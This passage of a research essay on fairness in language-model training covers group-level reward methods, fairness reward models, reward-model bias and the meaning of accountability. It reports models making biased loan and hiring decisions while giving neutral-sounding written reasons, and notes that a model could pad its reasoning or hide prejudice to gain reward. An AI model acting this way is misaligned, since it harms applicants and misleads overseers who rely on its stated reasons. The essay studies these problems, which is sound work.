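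Here q is the target share for the response's outcome, and p is that outcome's share among the *other* responses in the group. For a "he" story, five of the other seven stories also use "he", so the advantage is 2(0.5 − 5/7), or −0.43. For a "she" story, only one of the other seven uses "she", so it is 2(0.5 − 1/7), or +0.71. GRPO then subtracts the group's average as usual. These are the results for three groups:

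| Stories in the group | "He", before | "She", before | "He", after | "She", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six "he", two "she" | −0.43 | +0.71 | −0.29 | +0.86 |
| Four of each | +0.14 | +0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Two "he", six "she" | +0.71 | −0.43 | +0.86 | −0.29 |

Training makes the rarer pronoun more likely until the group is balanced. If the model overshoots and the other pronoun becomes rarer, the rewards change sign and correct it automatically. With an even target, the formula gives "she" a reward of 1 − 2p. This is the same as the changing reward derived earlier from the work of Zahavy and colleagues, except that p now comes from the current group instead of an average over earlier rounds.

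The formula leaves the response being scored out of p, because including it would tend to make training concentrate on fewer outcomes. The factor of 2 makes the average update follow the slope of the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target, so training moves towards the target. Subtracting the group's average brings back a little of the concentration. With 64 responses in a group, this moves the best policy at most 0.016 away from the target.

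The size of the credit also matters, especially for rare outcomes. Arabi and colleagues tested a simpler reward that kept only the sign of the advantage. They calculated that an outcome with a target of 0.1% would keep gaining probability until it reached about 1.1%.

Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that can describe a probability distribution correctly and still fail to follow it. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Training reduced this to 4%. The researchers then tested the model on 100 distributions from families absent from its training. They measured how much further its answers were from the target than a perfect sampler's. Training cut this error by 36%, compared with 19% for the best method that needed no training.

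Training the model directly on the target probabilities reduced the error almost as much, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 48%. The witness advantage left the MMLU score nearly unchanged and took about one hour on a single graphics processor. In another experiment, on survey answers and draws from an urn, the witness advantage removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts, but the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

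The method requires a finite list of outcomes and a program that can identify the outcome in each response. A program can easily find the pronoun in a story, but the credit would depend only on that pronoun, so a dull "she" story would gain as much as a good one. A developer would have to add a score for quality. The failed attempts to balance gender in stories about different occupations suggest that balance may also be harder to achieve in long texts than in one-word answers.

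### Scoring sets and selecting outputs

*Set reinforcement learning* scores several responses together and then assigns credit to each one. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models to try more varied approaches to mathematics problems. The method samples a group of responses, forms many smaller sets from it, and scores each set by multiplying its average reward by a measure of its diversity. It then subtracts the average score of all the sets from each set's score, and each response receives the average of these differences across the sets that contain it.

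The same procedure could balance pronouns. Suppose a model writes three "he" stories and one "she" story of equal quality, and a pair of stories scores 1 if it has both pronouns and 0 otherwise. Three of the six pairs score 1, so the average is 0.5. Every pair with the "she" story scores 1, which gives that story an advantage of 0.5. Each "he" story belongs to one pair that scores 1 and two that score 0, so its advantage is 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17. If p is the probability of "she", the average pair score is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. No fixed per-response score can produce this curve.

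With Poly-EPO, the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in several attempts rose by up to 20%. As a side effect of its score, a wrong answer can receive a positive advantage if it adds enough variety, which would matter for other uses.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and select among its outputs. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing the desired attribute at random from the target distribution, then prompting the model until it produces an output with that attribute. Suppose a model writes "she" in 10% of nurse stories and the target is 50%. Half the time the developer needs a "she" story, which takes ten attempts on average, and half the time a "he" story, which takes about 1.1. The developer therefore generates about 5.6 stories on average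 for each one kept.

The procedure matches the target exactly if the program that labels the outputs makes no mistakes, and it doesn't require knowing the model's original proportions. Another version uses less computation and matches the target to within an error that the user chooses in advance. Both versions change how often readers see a "she" story, but not what those stories are like. The researchers take no position on which target is right.

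Selection suits stories because nobody loses anything when the developer discards one. It would be harder to justify for loans. If a bank discarded an approval letter because it had already approved enough people from the applicant's group, the applicant could reasonably complain that the bank had not based its decision on their own finances, much as the employees did in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

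When people receive something in turn, the fairness of the next decision can depend on who has already received what. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B for two months. Another sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, people in B wait two months for any protection.

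The result therefore depends on when one checks. *Long-term fairness* is checked only at the end, where the plans are equal. *Periodic fairness* is checked at regular intervals, *anytime fairness* after every decision, and *bounded fairness* when some condition holds, such as after each million doses.

A score based only on the latest decision can't apply any of these standards, but one that also uses a memory of earlier decisions often can. Suppose a server hands out doughnuts one at a time, and Ana has had three and Ben one. One of the paper's measures adds one to each person's count, takes the logarithm of each result, and sums them. Giving the next doughnut to Ana makes the total ln 5 + ln 2, or 2.30. Giving it to Ben makes the total ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48, which is higher, so Ben should get it. If Ben had had three and Ana one, Ana should get it instead.

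Alamdari and colleagues applied the idea to simulated lending. Two groups of two applicants started with repayment probabilities of 50% and 90%, which rose after a repaid loan and fell after a default. The reward for each loan was the negative of the absolute gap between the two groups' loan totals after it. If one group has had five loans and the other three, another loan to the first scores −3 and a loan to the second scores −1. No fixed per-response score can rank policies by this gap, but the memory makes it possible to score the gap one decision at a time. All the learning methods they compared reached the required profit of 10%. The one that did best on fairness also learned from imagined cases in which the same decision followed a different history.

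*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows that memory creates a problem in long-running systems. The totals grow without limit, so a learning system keeps receiving values outside its past experience. In the paper's experiments, a system that kept its full history learned to share resources fairly over 500 steps, but over 10,000 steps it did no better than one without memory.

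They propose letting old decisions fade:

Z_t = γ · Z_(t−1) + u_t

Z_t is a person's remembered total after step t, u_t is what they receive at that step, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly past benefits lose weight. With γ at 0.9 and at most one unit per step, the total cannot exceed 10, and a past benefit loses half its weight after about seven steps. Systems with this kind of memory kept learning fair policies over the longest periods.

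The choice of γ also has moral consequences. Suppose Alice receives one unit at each of ten steps before Bob joins. With a perfect memory, Bob would have to receive the next ten units to catch up. With γ at 0.9, Alice's remembered total is about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he overtakes her after receiving five units. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that making Alice wait while Bob receives all ten could be unfair to her, since Bob wasn't there when she received hers. They also cite psychological evidence that people give less weight to distant events. That evidence describes how people judge, but it doesn't settle how quickly a bank should forget that it refused loans to a particular group.

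A language model answering separate users has no such memory unless someone supplies it. If the bank included its running totals in each prompt, even a fixed per-response score could take them into account. The case would then resemble the division of heirlooms, where one prompt and response contain everything needed for the comparison.

### What the comparison leaves unsettled

Comparison gives each response a score that training can use to produce a balanced policy, which the objection seemed to rule out. But a "she" story scores +0.71 in a group with six "he" stories, and the same story scores −0.43 in a group with six "she" stories. The story is no less fair in the second group, so the score shows which way the policy should move, not how fair the story is.

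Orney and colleagues point out, in defining set reinforcement learning, that any score for a set can be turned into a score for one response by averaging over all the sets that the response might belong to. The resulting score depends on the policy. In the pronoun example, a "she" story would score 1 − p, the current share of "he" stories. F3 therefore remains true when fairness means a balanced mix, because it concerns fixed per-response scores, and these scores change with the policy.

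This matters a great deal if someone presents the number as a rating of the response, though it matters little for training, where the developer cares about the policy. Once a model matches its target exactly, the expected witness advantage of every story is zero, and a reader who saw that zero labeled "Fairness" would learn nothing about the story.

The developer also needs to know which group each case belongs to. The pairs Demir and colleagues built state race or gender, and FiSCo relies on names, but most real prompts contain neither. Constraints on the reward model, such as those Choi and colleagues impose, also require this information. For outputs, a person or program has to label the attribute, and any labeling mistakes carry over into the balance.

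As with any quota, someone must also choose the target, and comparing more responses won't show which target is right. Even identical treatment is a choice of target, so Demir and colleagues had to decide pair by pair where it was appropriate. Phan and colleagues likewise warn that the midpoint of a political dispute isn't necessarily the consensus view.

Finally, the prompts have to resemble real use. Anthropic's test gives every pair equal weight and mostly covers American politics, and the company notes that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. A model that is even-handed on nine topics out of ten would score 90%. If the tenth topic accounted for 40% of real political questions, only 60% of those questions would be on topics it handles even-handedly.

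The choice of prompts determines what the bank's model learns. If a developer compared eight letters to the same applicant and set a target of 50% approvals, the model would learn to decide that person's application by chance. Group parity requires comparing letters to different applicants, and the mix of applicants has to match the people who will apply. Suppose the model learns an income threshold that half of each group meets in the training prompts. If only 30% of later minority applicants meet it, while half of majority applicants still do, the gap in approval rates will be 20 percentage points.

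## Whether fairness scores on single outputs make group outcomes fairer

A fixed per-response score can't rank policies by the gap between two groups, but raising the score might still narrow the gap. Suppose a bank's model refuses some minority applicants because its reasoning relies on stereotypes. Raising a score that penalizes stereotypes could then change who gets a loan. The score would be a proxy for group parity, and only experiments can show how well such a proxy works.

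### Scoring the reasoning behind a decision

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*. Language models often write a chain of reasoning steps before they answer, and the answer can vary between chains. Developers therefore sample many chains and take the majority answer. Hall and colleagues gave less weight in the vote to chains with prejudiced reasoning.

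The study used questions from BBQ, a benchmark of 50,000 questions about social stereotypes. Many of the questions leave out the information needed to answer them. One describes a Muslim person and a Hindu person running from a place where a bomb then exploded, and asks which of them may have just been out for a run. The right answer is that there is not enough information. Four Llama models reasoned about roughly 4,400 of these questions and produced 255,000 steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then checked each step for stereotypes and for assumptions about people based on their group. It labelled 53,500 steps as biased and the rest as unbiased.

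The researchers trained a model with one billion parameters to predict these labels. The result, the Fairness Reward Model, gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a chain's score r is the average over its steps. The weight of chain k in the vote is:

w_k = e^(r_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(r_j/τ)

A large τ makes this an ordinary majority vote, while a τ near zero gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring chains. Hall and colleagues used 32 chains per case, with τ at 0.2 for Llama models. In one example about a defendant, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.93 and a chain that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70, so with τ at 0.2 the neutral chain gets about 3.2 times the weight of the other.

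Suppose the bank's model generates 32 chains for one applicant, of which 18 end in refusal and 14 in approval. Eight of the refusals mention that the applicant's ethnic group often defaults, and they score 0.70. The other 24 chains discuss only the applicant's finances and score 0.93. Under a majority vote, the applicant doesn't get the loan. In the weighted vote, each of the eight counts as 0.32 of a vote and every other chain counts as one, so the refusals total 12.5 votes against 14 and the applicant gets the loan. If prejudiced chains appear mostly in minority applicants' cases, the gap in approval rates narrows, even though the scoring never compares one applicant with another.

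### Effects on group gaps

Hall and colleagues tested the model on three tasks it was not trained on. They measured how much error rates differed between groups, using the equalized odds and equal opportunity criteria.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Reported reduction in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | African American and white defendants | 25–75% (false positives) |
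| Civil Comments | Decide whether to remove an online comment | Comments mentioning different religions or sexual orientations | Up to 40% |
| Bias in Bios | Identify a person's occupation from a biography | Women and men | More than 20% |

Accuracy did not fall significantly on any task, and on Civil Comments it rose by about four points. Telling the model to reason fairly also narrowed some gaps, but it substantially reduced accuracy. A plain majority vote sometimes left a wider gap than a single chain, so the improvement came from the weights, not just from sampling more answers.

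The biggest absolute improvement was for religion in Civil Comments. The equalized odds gap, which is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates, started above 60 points and fell by more than 10, but most of it remained.

The scores also helped when Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer, wrote the reasoning. But on COMPAS, the equal opportunity gap, which here is the difference between groups in how often the model correctly flags people who reoffend, was larger than under majority voting. The equalized odds gap still shrank, because the false positive rates moved closer together by more than the true positive rates moved apart. The Fairness Reward Model scores the text for prejudice and uses neither criterion, so there was no guarantee that both would improve. The researchers set τ to 0.01 for Mistral, which gives a chain that scores 0.05 higher than another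 about 150 times the weight, so a few chains can decide the vote.

These results concern choosing among answers, and Hall and colleagues leave training on the scores to future work. Training could have a different effect, since a model rewarded for unprejudiced reasoning might stop making prejudiced decisions, or it might keep making them without writing the prejudice down.

### Errors in the fairness score

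The training labels were noisy. Three of the paper's authors each labelled a sample of 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 75% of steps, and they agreed with one another on 88%. But GPT-4o-mini called almost four-fifths of steps unbiased, and two labellers who both favour one label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.61 between the human labellers and only 0.23 between them and GPT-4o-mini.

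GPT-4o-mini sometimes flagged a step that only repeated a group's name from the question, another case of confusing use with mention. It also missed implicit prejudice and accepted invented details in the reasoning chain that fit a stereotype.

Averaging the step scores adds another error. In one COMPAS case, two reasoning chains both included the claim that African American defendants are more likely to reoffend. One chain ended in a verdict of low risk, based on the defendant's short record, while the other ended in a verdict of high risk, based partly on demographic factors. The chain whose verdict relied on race scored 0.7450, and the other scored 0.7443. With τ at 0.2, the vote would give them almost equal weight.

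This happens because every step counts equally, whether or not the conclusion depends on it. A chain with one stereotyped step scored 0.4 and three harmless steps scored 0.9 averages 0.78. Adding six more harmless steps raises the average to 0.85 without changing the decision or the reason for it. A model trained on this score could therefore get more reward by padding its reasoning.

### Discrimination that the reasoning does not mention

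The weighted vote approved the loan because eight of the chains that refused it gave openly prejudiced reasons. If those chains had cited the applicant's debts instead, they too would have scored 0.93, and the refusals would have won by 18 to 14. So the proxy can work when unequal outcomes come from reasons stated in the text, but it can't detect other causes. Hall and colleagues expect their model to be most sensitive to "overt textual bias" and less likely to detect bias that appears only in statistics.

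Experiments on hiring show that the second kind of bias is a practical problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. The models showed little bias in a simple version of the test. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. These gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

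The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications for these decisions. Removing names from the résumés didn't prevent the bias, which also appeared when an anonymous résumé listed membership of an alumni network at Morehouse College, where most students are Black.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for influences of this sort. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, it then writes two versions of each application, one emphasising the factor and one removing it. If the factor has no effect, about as many decisions should flip in one direction as in the other. The method reports an *unverbalized bias* when significantly more decisions flip in one direction and the model making the decisions cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped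 cases.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

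A grader looking for prejudice would find a plausible financial reason in both responses, and could tell which decision was wrong only if it already knew the bank's debt limit. One pair of responses also wouldn't prove much, since a difference of 3.7 percentage points is a net change of about 93 decisions in 2,500.

The search covered hiring and university admissions as well, across seven models. In hiring, the hidden effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points and favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black people. QwQ-32B, an open Chinese model, also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, and some employers would have good reason to prefer Spanish speakers. A third of the effects they report have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the general pattern is better supported than many individual estimates.

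Written reasoning has some value as evidence. One model openly cited many of the factors that another used without mentioning, and a grader would have a chance of catching them where they were cited. But the method counts even a statement that gender was "not a factor" as citing gender, so a model that cites a factor has not necessarily said that it used it.

Some stages of hiring produce no reasoning to score. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that summarise résumés and systems that rank applicants against a job posting. The summaries showed meaningful differences more often after changes that signalled race than after changes that signalled gender. The ranking models could be just as sensitive to irrelevant changes unrelated to demographics. Some apparent discrimination may therefore be general instability, though it still harms an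 applicant who loses a place on the list because of a name.

The remedy that worked for Karvonen and Marks was to edit the model's internal activations, without reading its output. They averaged the activations over prompts that signalled one group, did the same for another group, and took the difference as a direction that represents race or gender. While the model processed a new résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. General knowledge scores dropped by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 points for Gemma 3. The researchers still had to compare interview rates between groups to find out whether the edit had worked.

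### Whether the scores themselves treat groups equally

A grader can also discriminate, even if its scores are called fairness scores. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 language models that assessed call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered questions such as whether the worker had acknowledged the customer's concern. Changing details that should not matter, such as the worker's name, religion or level of formality, flipped between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts, depending on the model. More accurate models were not reliably more consistent, and instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

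The flip rate doesn't show which group loses. If 6% of verdicts change from yes to no and another 6% from no to yes, the flip rate is 12%, but both versions of the transcripts have the same share of favourable verdicts. Each worker with a flipped verdict has a complaint about individual treatment, even though there is no gap between groups.

Testing whether a reward model is fair first requires a definition of equal treatment. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, reasoned that expert work should earn the same average score in every academic field. They took 2,000 expert-written abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and had eight reward models score each abstract as the response to a request to write it. The averages differed significantly across fields in all eight models, and in each model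 at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed.

That finding is weak evidence about what training would do. If a reward model gave every answer about economics two extra points, economists' average reward would rise, but the trained policy would be the same, because the scores have no natural zero. The lack of a natural zero also undermines the paper's conclusion that the best reward models are the fairest. Song and colleagues divide the largest gap between fields by the model's average score, which gives 10% for ArmoRM and 263% for another model. A two-point gap is 200% of an average of 1, but if every score were ten points higher, the same gap would be 18% of the average.

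Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided this problem by measuring agreement between reward models and people. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world described themselves and rated models' answers to their own prompts. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they checked whether the reward model gave a higher score to the answer the person had rated higher. They did this for nine reward models and nine attributes.

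The largest difference in agreement between any two religious groups ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points across the reward models, compared with 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender. Part of this contrast arises because a maximum over many small groups tends to be larger than a maximum over a few big ones. For one reward model, a religious gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant, but differences by ethnicity were significant for all nine models and differences by location for eight. A policy trained on these scores would learn some groups' preferences more accurately than others'.

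*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested reward models on pairs of sentences in which one follows a stereotype and the other reverses it. Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, scored the reversal higher in 36% of pairs about gender, 42% about professions, 57% about race and 60% about religion. These opposite tendencies nearly cancel, so its overall figure of 49% looks neutral. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none significantly favored the reversal.

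Two tests of gender bias in the reward model ArmoRM also gave conflicting results. It chose almost evenly between sentences that differed only in a male or female pronoun, but it preferred the sentence that reversed a gender stereotype in only about a third of pairs. InternLM2-7B seemed to avoid stereotypes well, but in 56% of pairs it ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant one that contained a stereotype. Adding an instruction to continue the text removed that tendency, so the result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Among 24 reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not gender stereotypes. None of these tests involved training a policy, so they don't show how much of a reward model's bias would reach users.

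### Training a reward model to serve groups equally

Li and colleagues tried to repair two reward models by having a language model answer controversial questions from the perspectives of different groups, then retraining the reward models to give those answers more similar scores. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in the first model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the second. The second model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 84.9% to 73.9%. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy the equality requirement but would be useless for training a policy, so the method has to limit how far the model moves from its original settings.

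FARO, the method of Choi and colleagues, imposes a constraint that a constant score would not satisfy so cheaply, because the same training also has to predict human preferences. For each group i, it calculates:

q_i = E[P(chosen preferred to rejected) | group i]

The probability inside the brackets is the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability for the response that people chose. If q averages 70% on pairs from one group and 60% on pairs from another, the reward model matches the first group's preferences better, and the gap is 10 points. FARO adds a penalty to the usual loss and increases it while the gap exceeds a set tolerance. It therefore equalises how well the reward model matches human preferences across groups, not how favourable the responses are to each group.

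Choi and colleagues call this version demographic parity. They also define two others, named after equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. Their counterfactual fairness version compares groups among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age. It needs no causal model, so it is much weaker than the definition by Kusner and colleagues.

They trained reward models on PRISM and had them choose answers to BBQ questions. These are the bias scores on questions without enough information, where zero means no tendency towards stereotypes:

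| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on these questions changed little for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3. With the parity constraint, Gemma gave about as many wrong answers as before, but fewer of them matched a stereotype. In another test, the reward models picked the best of ten responses to prompts that mentioned various identities, and the chosen responses were less toxic on average.

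The table compares FARO with the original language models but not with a reward model trained on the same data without the constraint, so ordinary preference training may account for some of the improvement. Both tests use the reward to select answers, as Hall and colleagues did, and neither measures decisions about people. The clearest evidence on decisions comes from a classifier that Choi and colleagues trained on census data about employment. They applied the parity constraint directly to its predictions about people, and the gap between groups fell from 3.7 to 0.7 points without a loss of accuracy.

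For language models, the argument relies on a theorem that a policy trained on the FARO reward is at least as fair, apart from a small error, as one trained with the same β on an unconstrained reward. This is right about one quantity, β · ln(π/π_ref), which under the best policy differs between two responses by exactly as much as their rewards do. So if the reward model matches each group's preferences equally well, training strengthens the preferred responses equally well for each group, by the same measure.

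But the trained policy's decisions also depend on the reference model it started from. Suppose that people prefer an approval letter to a refusal for every qualified applicant, and that the reward model scores approval 0.1 higher than refusal in both groups. It then assigns people's choice a probability of 52.5% in each group, which satisfies FARO's parity constraint exactly. Suppose also that the reference model approves 60% of qualified majority applicants and 30% of qualified minority applicants. With β at 0.1, training multiplies everyone's odds of approval by about 2.7. The approval rates rise to 80% and 54%, leaving a gap of 26 points.

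Now suppose an unconstrained reward model gives approval a lead of 0.25 for minority applicants and 0.1 for the others. The model breaks the constraint by 3.7 points, but the approval rates become 84% and 80%. Decisions are more equal despite the less equal reward because the reward happens to offset the reference model's bias. The theorem therefore can't hold for gaps in decisions. Its proof assumes that reducing the disparity between groups in the reward always reduces it in the policy, which is false in this example.

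Choi and colleagues also prove that training can't increase a policy's disparity by more than √(2 · KL), where KL is the policy's drift from the reference model. This bound does apply to decisions, but it is loose. In the earlier example where training doubled a response's probability from 40% to 80%, the drift was 0.33, so the bound allows a gap between groups to grow by 81 percentage points.

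## What accountability means and who can be held to it

Comparing a bank's letters can show that it approves one group less often than another, but it can't show whether anyone has to answer for the difference, because that depends on who can question the bank and what happens if its answers are poor.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the person or body to whom the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

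Suppose a rejected loan applicant complains to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against banks. The bank has to explain the refusal and hand over its records. The ombudsman can ask why the 40% debt limit applies to someone with a very secure income, and may then conclude that the refusal was unjustified. If the bank has to reconsider, or suffers from the publicity, the case meets every part of the definition. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls the first step, giving reasons, *answerability*.

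Unlike some scholars, Bovens includes consequences in the definition, because an actor that risks nothing is merely volunteering information. The forum must be able to impose consequences but doesn't have to do so, and they don't have to be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen can't fine anybody but still obtain redress for people.

Transparency, participation and control are good practices, but they fall short of accountability. A bank that publishes its lending rules is transparent, but there may be no particular body that examines them. A bank that consults customers before setting a debt limit lets them participate, but accountability mainly concerns what the bank did afterwards. A government that orders banks to lend more controls them, but it holds them accountable only if they also have to explain themselves.

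An organisation usually answers to several forums with different standards. For a bank, a court decides whether it broke the law, an auditor checks its accounts, and journalists can question any of its conduct. An organisation can satisfy one forum while ignoring another. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites a finding that the World Bank was remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A score of 7 for Accountability would mean little for such an organisation unless the label also named the forum.

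### Accountability as a virtue

People also use the word more loosely, as praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a *mechanism*, the relationship between an actor and a forum, from accountability as a *virtue*. In the second sense, an accountable official behaves openly, responds to people's concerns and accepts responsibility. An official could have this virtue without any forum, because it is a quality of the official's own behaviour.

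Accountability as a virtue is hard to define because its standards vary with the role. In most European parliamentary systems, an accountable politician responds to the media, while an accountable civil servant stays loyal to the minister and avoids public appearances. Some measurement is still possible. The charity One World Trust rated 30 large organisations a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints. To rate transparency, it checked, for example, whether an organisation answered requests for information within a set time and let people appeal against a refusal.

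Accountability can therefore be given a numerical score. However, One World Trust scored organisations, and it based the scores on their procedures, not on the wording of a letter.

Bovens argues that the two kinds of accountability depend on each other. A forum can't judge conduct without some idea of good conduct, and standards mean little if nobody can enforce them. He also describes an "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at meeting the forum's requirements without doing their real work any better. Reward hacking is a similar problem in language models.

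### Related ideas

Writers on AI often use "accountability" interchangeably with several other words. The bank could have what each of them describes and still not be accountable:

| Idea | Meaning | The bank without accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Somebody's faulty action caused the harm, so they deserve blame | An engineer carelessly typed a debt limit of 4% instead of 40%, but nobody can make the engineer or the bank explain it |
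| Liability | Somebody has to compensate the victim | The bank pays a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal and explains nothing |
| Transparency | Outsiders can see how the system works | The bank publishes its model's code, but no forum examines it |
| Explainability | People can understand why the system reached a decision | Applicants can see that their debts caused the refusal, but the bank never has to defend its limit |
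| Traceability | Records link a decision to the data, software and people behind it | The records are complete, but no outsider can demand them |

A system can be transparent without being easy to explain. Lechterman recounts that when Reddit released the code that moderated its content, prominent computer scientists couldn't agree on how to interpret it.

Philosophers disagree about whether accountability requires responsibility. On one prominent view, people are accountable only for what they are responsible for. Helen Nissenbaum, however, holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do. Her view fits the bank's case better, since the director may have to answer for the engineer's typing error without having made it.

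Liability can also exist without blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recommends strict liability for some harms from AI, which means that a company has to pay even if nobody proves it did anything wrong. Strict liability compensates victims even when fault is hard to trace, but a company can pay without explaining anything.

### Why computers make it harder to find who must answer

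In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, apply them to machine learning.

She called the first barrier *many hands*. A bank might adapt a language model that another company trained, using data from a third company and software from a fourth. If the model rejects loan applicants it should approve, the fault could lie with any of them, or with a combination of choices that were harmless on their own.

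Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating errors as bugs that nobody could have prevented. This excuse is more plausible for statistical systems than for older software, because all statistical systems make some mistakes. A company that accurately describes its tumour detector as 94% accurate can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though people at the company decided that 6% was acceptable.

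People can also make *the computer a scapegoat*. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Some also cite trade secrets when refusing to let independent auditors examine their systems.

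Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the whole organisation as one actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member accountable, or judge individuals by what each contributed. Judging individual contributions is the fairest way to assign blame, but treating the organisation as one actor is often the most practical because the forum doesn't have to work out who did what. An ombudsman can order the bank to reconsider a loan without identifying the engineer.

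### The same sentence at two banks

If accountability is a mechanism, then A1, the first premise of the argument against scoring it, is true by definition. A2, the second premise, was that the text of a response doesn't determine who must answer to whom. For example, the bank that closed its review office but kept its letter template can still write "You may appeal to our review team", and so can a bank with a working review team. A score based on the prompt and response therefore can't distinguish the two banks.

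A critic could reply that the sentence is still evidence, because banks with a review team are more likely to mention one. Suppose 50 of 100 banks have a team, and the sentence appears in the letters of 40 of those 50 and 5 of the others. A grader who sees the sentence can then be 89% confident that the bank has a team, since 40 of the 45 banks using it have one.

Training the model on the grader's score would make the sentence useless as evidence. If the model learned to always include the sentence, all 100 banks would use it, and the grader's confidence should fall to 50%. The average score would rise without any bank hiring a reviewer, and the number of banks making a false promise would go from 5 to 50.

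Another reply is that a developer could give the grader the missing facts in a record of the deployment, including whether the review team exists and how many decisions it reversed last year. If the record is part of the prompt, even a fixed per-response score can reflect it. Then A3, the conclusion that a score based on the prompt and response can't track accountability, is false, provided that somebody checks the record. A2 still holds because the facts come from outside the response.

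Giving the grader a record of whether a working review team exists would help an auditor more than it would help training. Suppose the grader gives 8 points for accountability when the record shows such a team and 2 when it doesn't. A language model that writes letters can't set up a review team, so every possible response to a given prompt comes with the same record and gets the same number of points. Adding the same number to every response's score doesn't affect the trained policy.

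The grader could instead compare the letter with the record and deduct points when the letter mentions a team that doesn't exist. Training would then teach the model at the bank without a team to stop mentioning one. The letters would become more accurate, but the bank would be no more accountable.

### Accountable conduct in a response

A1 is false if accountability is a virtue, because a virtue depends on how the actor behaves. A model that admits a mistake and corrects it seems to display this virtue. Lechterman describes an accountable person as "robustly disposed" to answer for their conduct, welcome scrutiny and take responsibility for harm.

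Because the definition includes the word "robustly", a single response is weak evidence of accountability. Suppose the bank's model admits an arithmetic error when a customer points it out politely, but denies the same error when the customer mentions a lawyer. The reply to the polite customer would look accountable, though the model lacks the disposition. A developer would have to test the model's policy in many situations, especially those where admitting a mistake could have bad consequences.

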